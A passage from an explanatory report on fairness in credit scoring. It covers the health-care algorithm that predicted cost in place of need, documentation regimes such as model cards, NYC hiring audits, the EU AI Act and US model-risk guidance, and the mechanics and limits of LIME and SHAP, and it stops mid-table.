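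Finally, a model that was fair at launch may become unfair later. In one of the OCC's examples, a score that once corresponded to 60 good accounts for every bad one later corresponds to only 30, although higher scores still indicate lower risk. If this happened in only one group, the same score would no longer indicate the same risk across groups, and a report that pooled the groups would obscure the change. Lenders can compare new applicants with the development data almost at once, but the OCC noted that applicants' creditworthiness may take 18 to 24 months to become apparent. Monitoring reports split by group and a dated log of changes to the cut-off and marketing would help a reviewer find out when and why a gap opened.

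Many of these records require knowing who belongs to which group. US lenders outside the mortgage market are generally not allowed to ask applicants their race, so they have to estimate it or work without it.

### A health-care algorithm with the wrong target

The best-known case of a biased target comes from medicine. US hospitals and insurers use commercial risk scores to select patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used score at a large academic hospital. They had the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme.

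The researchers compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, and White patients had 3.8. In a simulation that removed this gap, the share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the coming year and was about equally accurate for both races. But care for Black patients cost around $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The score therefore understated the needs of patients who received less care.

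To test this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same inputs and changed only the target.

| Target | Black share of the highest-risk 3% |
|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company replaced the target with one that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

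A file that listed "total cost next year" as the target would have shown a reviewer where to look, but it would not have revealed the harm. The researchers found that by linking scores to race and to a separate measure of health. Ordinary validation would not have revealed it either, because comparing predicted costs with actual costs tests only how well the model predicts cost. Lenders are somewhat better placed, since default is closer to what they care about than cost is to medical need, but they still need to check that a recorded default means the same thing in each group.

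### Datasheets, model cards and bank files

Researchers have proposed standard forms for recording such choices. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) lists questions for a dataset's creators, from why they made it to who will maintain it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a short document to accompany a trained model. Banks keep longer internal files because US supervisors have for years advised them to manage "model risk", the danger that a faulty or misused model does damage.

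| | Datasheet | Model card | Bank model-risk file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | A dataset | A trained model | A model from design to retirement |
| Main readers | People who may build on the data | People who may use the model | The bank's validators and its examiners |
| Fields that bear on fairness | How the creators sampled people; which subgroups appear, and how often; what is missing; who assigned the labels | Intended and unsuitable uses; results for each group and for combinations of groups; decision thresholds | Purpose; relevance of the data; assumptions and limits; validation results; overrides and later changes |

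The model card comes closest to a fairness test because it is meant to report error rates by group. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted results for combinations of groups, since a model can do well for women and for older people but badly for older women. Neither public form was designed for credit, so a lender could complete both without saying how it handled past refusals.

The bank file has a different advantage in that someone other than the builder is supposed to challenge it. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk called this "effective challenge". As O'Shaughnessy described it, the challengers needed independence, technical skill and enough influence to force changes. O'Shaughnessy thought that this process would suit explanation tools too, for instance to test whether some data could serve as a proxy for a protected characteristic. The guidance also called for documentation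 detailed enough that "parties unfamiliar with a model can understand how the model operates" (quoted in Society of Actuaries, 2016).

Outsiders cannot see how well banks fill in their files, but they can inspect public model cards. In *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Fewer than half of the roughly 75,000 models there had a card, but those that did accounted for most downloads. Developers filled in the training section most often. Fewer than one card in five had anything under limitations, and the same was true of evaluation, where results by group would go.

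Dataset documentation has a similar gap. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) studied 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. The section on considerations for using the data, which covers social impact, biases and limitations, received the smallest share of the text. Hugging Face hosts mostly language and image models, often from volunteers, so these figures can't be used to estimate what banks do. Still, when documentation is voluntary, developers seem to describe how they built a model more readily than where it fails.

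### New York's published hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results and tell candidates about the tool. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* states that employers who break these rules face civil penalties. The posted summary gives selection rates and adverse impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It does not describe the model's target or features, and no ratio counts as failing.

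For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit report, but the compliance rate may be higher, because the law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer without a posted audit may be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell which of these is true.

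The city also had trouble identifying non-compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one. The sample is too small to support a citywide rate. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors called enforcement "ineffective". The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

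DCI Consulting noted that the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. Better complaint handling will have a limited effect, because applicants who do not know that a tool screened them have no reason to complain. A public register of every employer that uses such a tool would help more, because missing audits would then be easy to notice.

### What the EU will require for credit scoring

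The EU's AI Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, apart from those that detect fraud. It divides duties between providers, which develop a system or put their name on it, and deployers, which use it. A credit bureau that sells scores is a provider, a bank that buys them is a deployer, and a bank that builds its own model is both.

The data rules in Article 10 cover several of the steps described above. Providers must write down their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, a question nobody answered properly for the health-care algorithm. They must also examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination, take steps against those biases and identify gaps in the data. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the lender will use the system.

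Article 11 requires technical documentation, and an annex to the Act lists its contents. These include what the system is designed to optimise, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and selection of the training data, and how the provider tested for potentially discriminatory impacts. The annex also requires "datasheets", a form of documentation that researchers proposed in 2018. Article 13 requires that deployers receive instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.

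A reviewer could answer most questions about the small lender from a complete file of this kind, but few people will have access to it. The provider keeps the technical documentation for the authorities, and the bank gets the instructions. Refused applicants get neither, although the Act gives them a separate right to an explanation. For credit scoring, the provider also certifies its own compliance, without an outside assessor.

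Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, noted that the Act sets obligations without concrete technical requirements. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail. Until they do, providers have to decide for themselves what counts as "sufficiently representative", and the Act does not choose among the conflicting measures of fairness. Hummel and colleagues also noted that the Act says little about the needs of the person who works with the system, such as a bank's loan officer. However, deployers must keep logs, assign trained people to oversee the system, and make sure that any input data they control are relevant and representative.

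These duties were due to start in August 2026, but according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. Until then, European lenders can build models without compiling the file. Older systems are covered only if their design changes significantly.

### What US supervisors ask of banks

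US banks have less to document about their models than they did a year ago. In April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps the idea of effective challenge and the advice to validate and monitor models. In its two-sentence section on documentation, the agencies wrote that adequate documentation helps with continuity of operations, tracking recommendations and fixing models. The section no longer includes the standard that someone unfamiliar with a model should be able to understand it.

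The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", whereas the 2011 version referred to adverse consequences generally. This affects which models get attention. Banks are to rank their models by purpose and by exposure, such as portfolio size, so a model for a small loan product might reject many applicants from one group and still count as immaterial.

The sections on development, validation and monitoring do not mention fair lending or protected groups. They do recommend "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's outputs with what happened later. The health-care algorithm could have passed that check, because its cost predictions were accurate for both Black and White patients.

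The guidance excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical or economic theory behind them. If the small lender's manager made up the moving penalty, the scorecard might not count as a model, even though a made-up penalty needs more scrutiny than one fitted to data. The agencies also excluded generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank for ignoring it, although they can still act on violations of law.

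The accompanying bulletin, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the 1997 guide to credit scoring, which gave advice on development samples, overrides and proxies. For example, the guide advised examiners to be suspicious of a separate scorecard for people whose main language was Spanish, because language could stand in for national origin. The fair-lending laws remain, but examiners have lost a text that connected those laws to the steps of building a scorecard. In July 2025, the OCC had already weakened its handbook for examiners, *Fair Lending* (2023), by removing the references to disparate impact.

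The old guide was not very strict. It treated a feature as justified by business necessity if the feature was statistically related to loan performance and had an "understandable relationship" to creditworthiness. The OCC would then look no further. Selbst and Barocas criticised this kind of reliance on intuition, which could have let a familiar but harmful feature through.

In November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for AI titled after the Trump administration's new name for the technology. The framework is for examiners, and the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Its list of uses includes credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, and its sixteen components include data governance, testing, and documentation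 and auditability. However, the OCC (2026) explained in the first footnote that the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems, and that the principles from April apply to other models. An ordinary credit model, which estimates the chance of default from an applicant's records, therefore stays mainly under the April guidance.

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, criticised the framework later that month. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group complained that the framework does not address the risk that AI will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

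The first complaint is partly right. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, shows that the OCC recognises in the compliance component that opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a violation. But the OCC suggests only that a bank "may consider" compliance at each stage of a system's life. The governance component is just as mild, since it says that boards and senior managers "may" set a risk appetite for AI and name accountable executives, which is much weaker than making them responsible for doing so. That passage also supports the complaint about inconsistency, because in its introduction the OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk and adds that banks need no separate risk appetite for it.

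In a broader submission to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee in August, Better Markets (2026) argued that leaving generative and agentic AI out of the April guidance let banks govern their riskiest systems with no rulebook. The November framework gives examiners a reference on those systems but sets no expectations for banks, so most of the objection stands. The group also argued that AI discriminates largely through neutral-looking proxies, and that disparate-impact analysis is often the only way to detect this.

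In a further report in November, Better Markets called for a guaranteed explanation whenever AI contributes to an adverse credit decision, and for independent audits of lending models. An auditor could ask a bank how it chose its target and what it did about past refusals, but the April guidance gives the bank little reason to have recorded the answers.

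## How explanations are computed and what they say about groups

An auditor who cannot interpret a model and has little documentation for it can still test it by changing some of an applicant's details and recording how the prediction changes. Post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP automate this to produce feature attributions, which assign each feature a share of the credit for a prediction. Both methods explain one person's prediction at a time, so an auditor has to combine many explanations to learn about groups.

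### LIME

LIME approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near one applicant. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME works in four steps.

1. The program makes many altered copies of the applicant, each with some features changed.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the predictions.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the applicant.
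4. It picks a few features and fits a linear model to the weighted predictions. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² and πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

Here f is the original model, x is the applicant, z is an altered copy and z′ is a simplified description of that copy. L adds up the squared errors of g, and πₓ makes errors on distant copies count less. D measures distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The last term, Ω, penalises complexity, for instance by allowing only a few features.

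The small lender's score is already linear, so LIME could recover its weights of 10 and −15. The lender's approvals are harder to explain because they jump from no to yes at 20 points. For a frequent mover in income band 1, LIME could create copies of the applicant that differ only in income. If the copies reach one band in each direction, the lender refuses all of them, and income gets a coefficient of zero. If they cover all five bands with equal weight, the lender approves only those in band 4, and income gets a coefficient of 0.2 per band. Both explanations are accurate for their own neighbourhood, but an applicant who received only the first would think income did not matter.

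Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledged that a model may be so nonlinear, even close to the applicant, that no linear explanation is faithful. Users can at least check how well the linear model fits the altered copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook the uncertainty that the fitting procedure itself introduces.

LIME can still expose flaws that don't show up in accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right 94% of the time on held-out posts. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism. This word clearly has nothing to do with religion, but a proxy in a credit model is harder to recognise because a feature like moving house may look sensible.

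### SHAP

SHAP adapts a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players join one at a time, and each gets credit for the amount by which the winnings grow when they join. Because this amount can depend on who joined earlier, the method averages it over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as players and the gap between an applicant's prediction and the average prediction as the winnings. Feature i then receives

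φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. The value v(S) is the average prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Two features can be ordered in only two ways. Suppose a frequent mover in band 3 has 15 points and the small lender refuses them. The lender approves 44% of all applicants, 60% of those in band 3 and 20% of frequent movers.

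| Order | Change when income becomes known | Change when moving becomes known |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | From 44% to 60%: +16 | From 60% to 0%: −60 |
| Moving first | From 20% to 0%: −20 | From 44% to 20%: −24 |
| SHAP value (average) | −2 | −42 |

The two values add up to −44, the difference between this applicant's approval chance of zero and the average of 44%. Income gets a slightly negative value although band 3 is above average, because frequent movers need to be in band 4.

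Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the credit meets three conditions. The attributions must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get no credit, and a feature must not lose credit when a change to the model makes it contribute more. They found that LIME produces the same values if it weights the copies in a particular way, but its usual weights can break the first or third condition. But the proof does not specify how to calculate v(S), and that choice matters a great deal when a model leaves out a protected characteristic.

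### Importance and disparity

For a linear score whose features are independent of each other, the SHAP formula reduces to

attribution = weight × (applicant's value − average value).

The small lender's applicants meet this condition, since 40% of people in every income band move often. The average band is 2, so income contributes −20, −10, 0, 10 or 20 points to the score. Moving frequency contributes −9 points for frequent movers and +6 for everyone else. Analysts usually rank features by the average size of these contributions, ignoring the sign. To find the source of a disparity, they should keep the sign and average within each group.

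| | Income | Moving house |
|---|---|---|
| Average size, all applicants | 12 | 7.2 |
| Average contribution in group A | 0 | +3 |
| Average contribution in group B | 0 | −3 |
| Part of the gap in mean score | 0 | 6 |

Income is the more important feature overall, but moving house accounts for the whole 6-point gap between the groups' mean scores of 17 and 11. A reviewer who looked only at the top-ranked feature would therefore investigate the wrong one. Income matters a lot to individuals' scores, but its effects cancel out when the groups are compared because both groups have the same incomes. The same calculation for approvals assigns the entire gap of 16 percentage points to moving house.

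*Beyond XAI* (Pi, 2023) describes how SHAP values can split a difference in approval rates by feature. *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, Gill and Schmidt, 2019) recommends something similar for finding the features that most harm a protected group when a model has many inputs. Both uses require the analyst to know or estimate each applicant's group, and anyone with that information can calculate the adverse impact ratio without an explanation method. SHAP then helps to locate the source of a gap that this simpler test has found.

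It can even be ambiguous which feature the gap comes from. Suppose again that the lender adds renting as a feature, and that all frequent movers rent and nobody else does. Several scorecards that weight moving and renting differently then give any particular applicant the same score, but SHAP, if it treats the features as independent, divides the gap between them differently for each scorecard.

| Points for moving | Points for renting | Gap from moving | Gap from renting |
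|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| −10 | −5 | 4 | 2 |
| −40 | +25 | 16 | −10 |

In the last row, renting appears to help group B by 10 points. The card's arithmetic does give this result, but no applicant can benefit from it without also incurring the penalty for moving.

### A characteristic that the model leaves out

To calculate v(S), SHAP has to fill in the features that are not in S, and it can do so in two ways. The interventional version draws them from the whole population. The conditional version, which some researchers call observational, draws them from people who share the features in S. If S contains only a person's membership in group B, the interventional version uses the population's 40% rate of frequent moves, and the conditional version uses group B's rate of 60%.

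SHAP can also take the applicants' group membership as a third feature, although the lender's score does not use it. The two versions then give these results for a frequent mover in group B.

| | Moving house | Group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −9 | 0 |
| Conditional | −7.5 | −1.5 |

In the interventional version, group membership gets zero because changing it never changes the score. In the conditional version, learning that an applicant is from B lowers the expected score to 3 points below average, since members of B move more often. If it is already known whether the applicant moves often, learning the group doesn't change the expected score. Averaging −3 and 0 over the two orders gives −1.5. Across all applicants, the conditional version assigns half of the 6-point gap to group membership.

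A non-zero value therefore does not prove that the model uses the group, and a zero does not prove that the group makes no difference to people's scores. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) pointed out that a group the model does not use is guaranteed a value of zero only in the interventional version. Users can easily miss this because Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but proposed an approximation that treats features as independent, which amounts to the interventional version.

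Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, showed the effect on health records from 25,535 Americans. They used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict deaths within five years, and deliberately left out body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no credit, while conditional SHAP gave it some because it is correlated with the features in the model. The researchers suggested that the conditional version could reveal when a model depends indirectly on an excluded sensitive feature. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) likewise said it could help diagnose redlining, where lenders refuse people because of their neighbourhood. But Chen and colleagues conceded that ordinary correlation analysis could also find such proxies. For the small lender, a table of how often each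 group moves would be enough.

The interventional version is more useful to a refused applicant. Chen and colleagues fitted a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, an online lender, and ranked each applicant's features by both versions. They then reset the features to their average values one by one, starting at the top of each ranking. The predicted risk of default fell far more when they followed the interventional ranking, because the conditional ranking spread credit over features that the model barely used.

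Researchers still disagree about which version should be the default. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended the interventional version for almost every purpose, because the conditional one treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred the conditional version for risk management, because the interventional one tests the model on combinations of features that real people never have. In the renting example, these would include frequent movers who own their homes. The conditional version splits the 6-point gap evenly between moving and renting on all three scorecards. An auditor should use the interventional version to learn what the card does and the conditional version to learn what the scores reveal about people.

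### Causes and justifications

Despite its name, interventional SHAP changes only the numbers that go into the model. The frequent mover's −9 points measure the effect of moving house on the score. They do not show that moving causes default, or that a borrower who stayed put would be less likely to default. They also do not explain why members of group B move more often, which may be because they prefer to or because landlords offer them only short leases. Many people would consider the disparity worse in the second case, but SHAP would produce the same figures in both.

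The attributions also cannot show whether the lender has a good reason to use the feature. A frequent mover gets an attribution of −9 whether the lender fitted the 15-point penalty to thousands of past loans or a manager invented it. LIME and SHAP take a model and some applicants as inputs and need no record of who repaid, so they cannot show whether frequent movers are riskier or whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

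### Limits on what an attribution can reveal

Changing a feature with a small attribution can still reverse a decision, although people often read attributions as a guide to what the model would do if a feature changed. For the frequent mover in band 3, income had a SHAP value of −2 out of −44, which makes it look almost irrelevant, but one more income band would have got this applicant the loan. A counterfactual explanation, which states what change would have reversed the decision, could have shown this directly.

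Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem is general. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear, in their sense, if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks, have both properties.

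A model whose only feature is income shows why completeness is a problem. Suppose an applicant's score is 20 and the average is 14. Completeness requires income's attribution to be 6, whether the score rises, falls or stays flat as income increases around this applicant's level. A positive attribution therefore does not mean that more income would raise the score, and an attribution of zero does not mean that income has no effect.

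The full proof extends this idea to any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution value. A sufficiently flexible class of models contains one that has both. In the worst case, someone who sees only the attribution can therefore do no better than guess whether the model is rising or falling. Their chances of correctly recognising a rising model and a falling one add up to at most 100%, which a coin flip also achieves. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough for the theorem to apply.

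The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods work correctly. It is also a worst-case result, so the methods might work better on the networks lenders train than on the ones in the proof. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues retrained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and compared the attributions with the networks' responses to small changes in a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. On tabular data, simpler local methods such as LIME could do better. The researchers recommended measuring a feature's effect directly by running the model many times with the feature changed.

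This problem affects a breakdown of a disparity less, because SHAP values are additive and the parts always sum to the gap. But if one feature accounts for most of the gap in a complex model, an auditor cannot infer that a smaller penalty on that feature would narrow it. To find out, the auditor would need to change the model and count the approvals again.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proved a different impossibility result, in which a single group of correlated features causes the difficulty even when the model is very simple. To address this, it proposes attributing predictions to groups of features instead of individual ones. In the renting example, an auditor could treat moving and renting as one item, "housing", which accounts for 6 points on all three scorecards.

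*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a person learns from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. The paper starts with all the models that the recipient considers possible, such as all decision trees. The prediction for one applicant eliminates some of them, and the explanation may eliminate more. The paper calls the explanation informative if it also reduces the number of ways the model might treat a random sample of other people.

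By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited size. Such a tree can have a branch for almost every applicant, so the SHAP values for one person are consistent with every possible pattern of decisions about others. Collecting more explanations does not help the auditor, because the result holds for any finite number of them. SHAP becomes informative if the auditor knows that the tree is shallow. The same contrast holds for other methods. Counterfactual explanations, for example, are informative only if the auditor knows a limit on how fast the model's predictions can change.

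Günther and colleagues conclude that people who receive an explanation should also be told how simple or stable the model is. That would be more practical than requiring readable models, since a neural network can have stable predictions and still be impossible to read. For very shallow trees, though, a reviewer might as well read the tree itself.

### Disagreement between explanations

Günther and his co-authors also cite several studies in which different methods gave widely different explanations of the same decision. An auditor who wants the explanation with the highest fidelity has to choose among researchers' conflicting measures of fidelity. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares some of these measures. One, sufficiency, is whether the model still makes the same prediction when given only the features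 named in an explanation. Another, comprehensiveness, is whether the prediction changes when those features are removed.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has a low income and moves often, and also anyone who has missed payments and wants a large loan. One applicant has all four problems. An explanation that names low income and frequent moves does well on sufficiency, because those two facts alone would lead to a refusal. It fails on comprehensiveness, because without them the lender would still refuse the applicant for the missed payments and large loan. An explanation that names low income and missed payments does well on comprehensiveness, because removing both would get the applicant the loan. It fails on sufficiency, because those two facts alone would not lead to a refusal.

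Shanklin and colleagues proved that these two measures and a third can disagree on how to rank two explanations, so choosing a measure is not a neutral technical decision. They argued that the purpose of the explanation should guide the choice, and applied this to adverse action notices, the statements of reasons that US lenders must send to people they refuse. They found that this setting justified some parts of a bank's proposed method for picking the reasons but did not settle others. A lender free to choose both the method and the measure could also pick the combination that makes its model look best, which is one way of fairwashing.

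### The dispute over the value for fairness

Many researchers nevertheless regard explanation as a major help against discrimination. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* recommends it for uncovering hidden correlations between protected characteristics and other features. Baker and Xiang (2023), in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, went further and concluded that explanation "strongly supports" fairness. They argued that if SHAP or LIME revealed that an applicant's gender was the largest reason for refusing a home loan, the developers would know they had a clear bias to correct.

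Their survey describes a study of models that predicted reoffending by juveniles. LIME showed that the models relied largely on fixed traits such as sex and nationality when these were available. Models with such inputs also had larger disparities and were more likely to wrongly label men and foreigners as future reoffenders. Baker and Xiang considered LIME essential to this discovery. But LIME could identify sex and nationality only because the models used them as inputs, and comparing error rates, not LIME, showed who was harmed. Another of their examples is Gopher, a system that searches for the groups of training records that cause a bias. Its explanations are useful, but it too starts from a measure of unfairness.

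US lenders generally cannot use protected characteristics as inputs, as Hall and colleagues pointed out, so the home-loan example would rarely arise there. They called explanation "not a frontline fairness tool" and advised lenders to test for disparate impact first, then use explanations to understand what they found. This approach suits the small lender, because a count of approvals reveals the 16-point gap and the SHAP breakdown then shows the moving penalty.

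The most thorough criticism comes from Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*. They sorted the claims in 175 articles into seven types, from the vague claim that explanation helps achieve fairness to more specific ones about measuring unfairness, tracing its sources and reducing it. They found that many articles did not specify which kind of fairness was meant or how an explanation would bring it about.

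Some of the articles treated a low attribution for a protected characteristic as evidence that a model treats groups equally. Deck and colleagues replied that a low attribution is neither sufficient nor necessary for equal outcomes. At the small lender, group membership has an interventional attribution of zero, but the approval rates are 52% and 36%, so a low attribution is not sufficient. It is not necessary either, because if the lender lowered the pass mark to 10 points for group B only, group membership would affect the decision, but the approval rates would be much closer, at 52% and 56%.

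The second rule would count as disparate treatment, which many people consider unfair in itself. Deck and colleagues did not dismiss that view but wanted researchers to state and defend it. A fairness test that fails a system only for using a protected characteristic rests on the assumption that all other group differences come from personal choices. If some come from past injustice, using the characteristic may make decisions fairer. For example, wealthier students can afford to retake college entrance tests, so the same score may predict different results in different groups.

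This also makes automatic repairs risky. Some researchers have proposed dropping any protected characteristic that receives a high attribution from LIME. If frequent moves predict default only in group A, dropping group membership would hurt members of group B, because the lender could no longer exempt them from the penalty for frequent moves.

No explanation method can assess some other aspects of fairness. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) accepts that explanations can in principle help uncover direct discrimination, but it treats how the problem is framed, where the data come from and how power is distributed as separate matters. For instance, an explanation of the small lender's score cannot show whether the lender advertised its loans only in neighbourhoods where members of A live.

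Attributions might still reveal unequal treatment that outcome tests miss. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) imagined two loan applicants who differ only in their group and are both approved. The model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. Comparing approval rates would not reveal that the model judges the two applicants by different standards. Popoola and Sheppard therefore proposed that people who are alike in every relevant respect should receive the same distribution of explanations, regardless of group.

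They also argued that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model meets this requirement, because that requires causal assumptions that the data alone cannot supply. Someone also has to decide which features are relevant. If income and moving house are both relevant, the small lender meets the requirement, since frequent movers with the same income get the same attributions in both groups. If only income is relevant, the lender fails, because among people with the same income, 60% of group B and 20% of group A get the −9 points for moving.

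## Tests of explanation tools on credit models

The impossibility results for SHAP and similar methods describe worst cases, so a lender also needs to know how the methods perform on a realistic credit model. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group in Washington, and a team at Stanford's business school studied this in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark et al., 2023). They tested commercial tools from seven companies (Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) and free ones, including SHAP and LIME. They published their first results in 2022 and updated them in July 2023. They knew of no other independent public evaluation of such tools under US consumer lending rules.

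### The models and the data

The researchers used US credit-bureau records from 2009 to 2017. They picked more than 600,000 people who had applied for a credit card in late 2011 or early 2012, and trained four models to predict who would seriously default on any card within two years.

| Model | Features | Accuracy (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
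| XGBoost, which adds up many decision trees | 652 | 0.871 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 |

The AUC is the chance that a model gives a random defaulter a higher predicted risk than a random repayer, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Four of the companies also supplied their own models.

Blattner and colleagues judged the tools on fidelity, consistency and usability. Consistency means different tools pick the same features, and usability means someone can act on the results, for instance by building a fairer model. For the fairness tests, they compared non-Hispanic White applicants with Black and Hispanic applicants. They inferred race from names and addresses because credit files do not record it.

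### Marking answers without an answer key

The researchers compared the features a tool picked with features picked at random, and with the features most closely correlated with the tool's picks. They could not mark a tool's answer right or wrong, because nobody knows the true reasons why a model with 652 inputs refused a particular person. A tool that does no better than random selection is useless to the lender, even if its answers look plausible.

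Suppose one tool attributes the small lender's 16-point gap in approval rates to moving house, and another attributes it to income. The first test reweights the applicants so that the feature each tool identifies has the same distribution in both groups. Giving B's frequent movers less weight, so that they make up 20% of the group as in A, raises B's approval rate from 36% to 52% and closes the gap, so the first tool passes. The second tool fails because reweighting by income changes nothing, since the groups already have the same incomes.

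The second test, perturbation, changes the blamed feature in the applicants' favour and reruns the model. If the lender records every applicant as rarely moving, 60% of each group pass and the gap disappears in this test too.

The two tests can give different results when features overlap. Suppose again that all frequent movers rent and nobody else does, and that the scorecard does not use renting. A tool that attributes the disparity to renting passes the reweighting test, because equalising the share of renters also equalises the share of movers. It fails the perturbation test, because changing "rents" to "owns" does not change any score. In the evaluation, reweighting a feature reduced disparities a lot and perturbing it alone reduced them less, as expected if the models drew the same information from many correlated features.

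### How well the tools explained refusals

US lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons, and they usually give up to four. Blattner and colleagues therefore took 3,000 applicants for whom the XGBoost model predicted a default risk above 10%, and used each tool to identify the four features that counted most against each person.

They then looked for another applicant with nearly the same values for those four features. If the four features explain a refusal, the model should also refuse the second applicant. They also ran a perturbation test, in which they improved the values of the four features and counted how many people the model would then approve. The table gives averages, and "complex" refers to the two models with 652 features.

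| Who chose the four features | Lookalikes approved, complex | Lookalikes approved, logistic | Approved after changes, complex | Approved after changes, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
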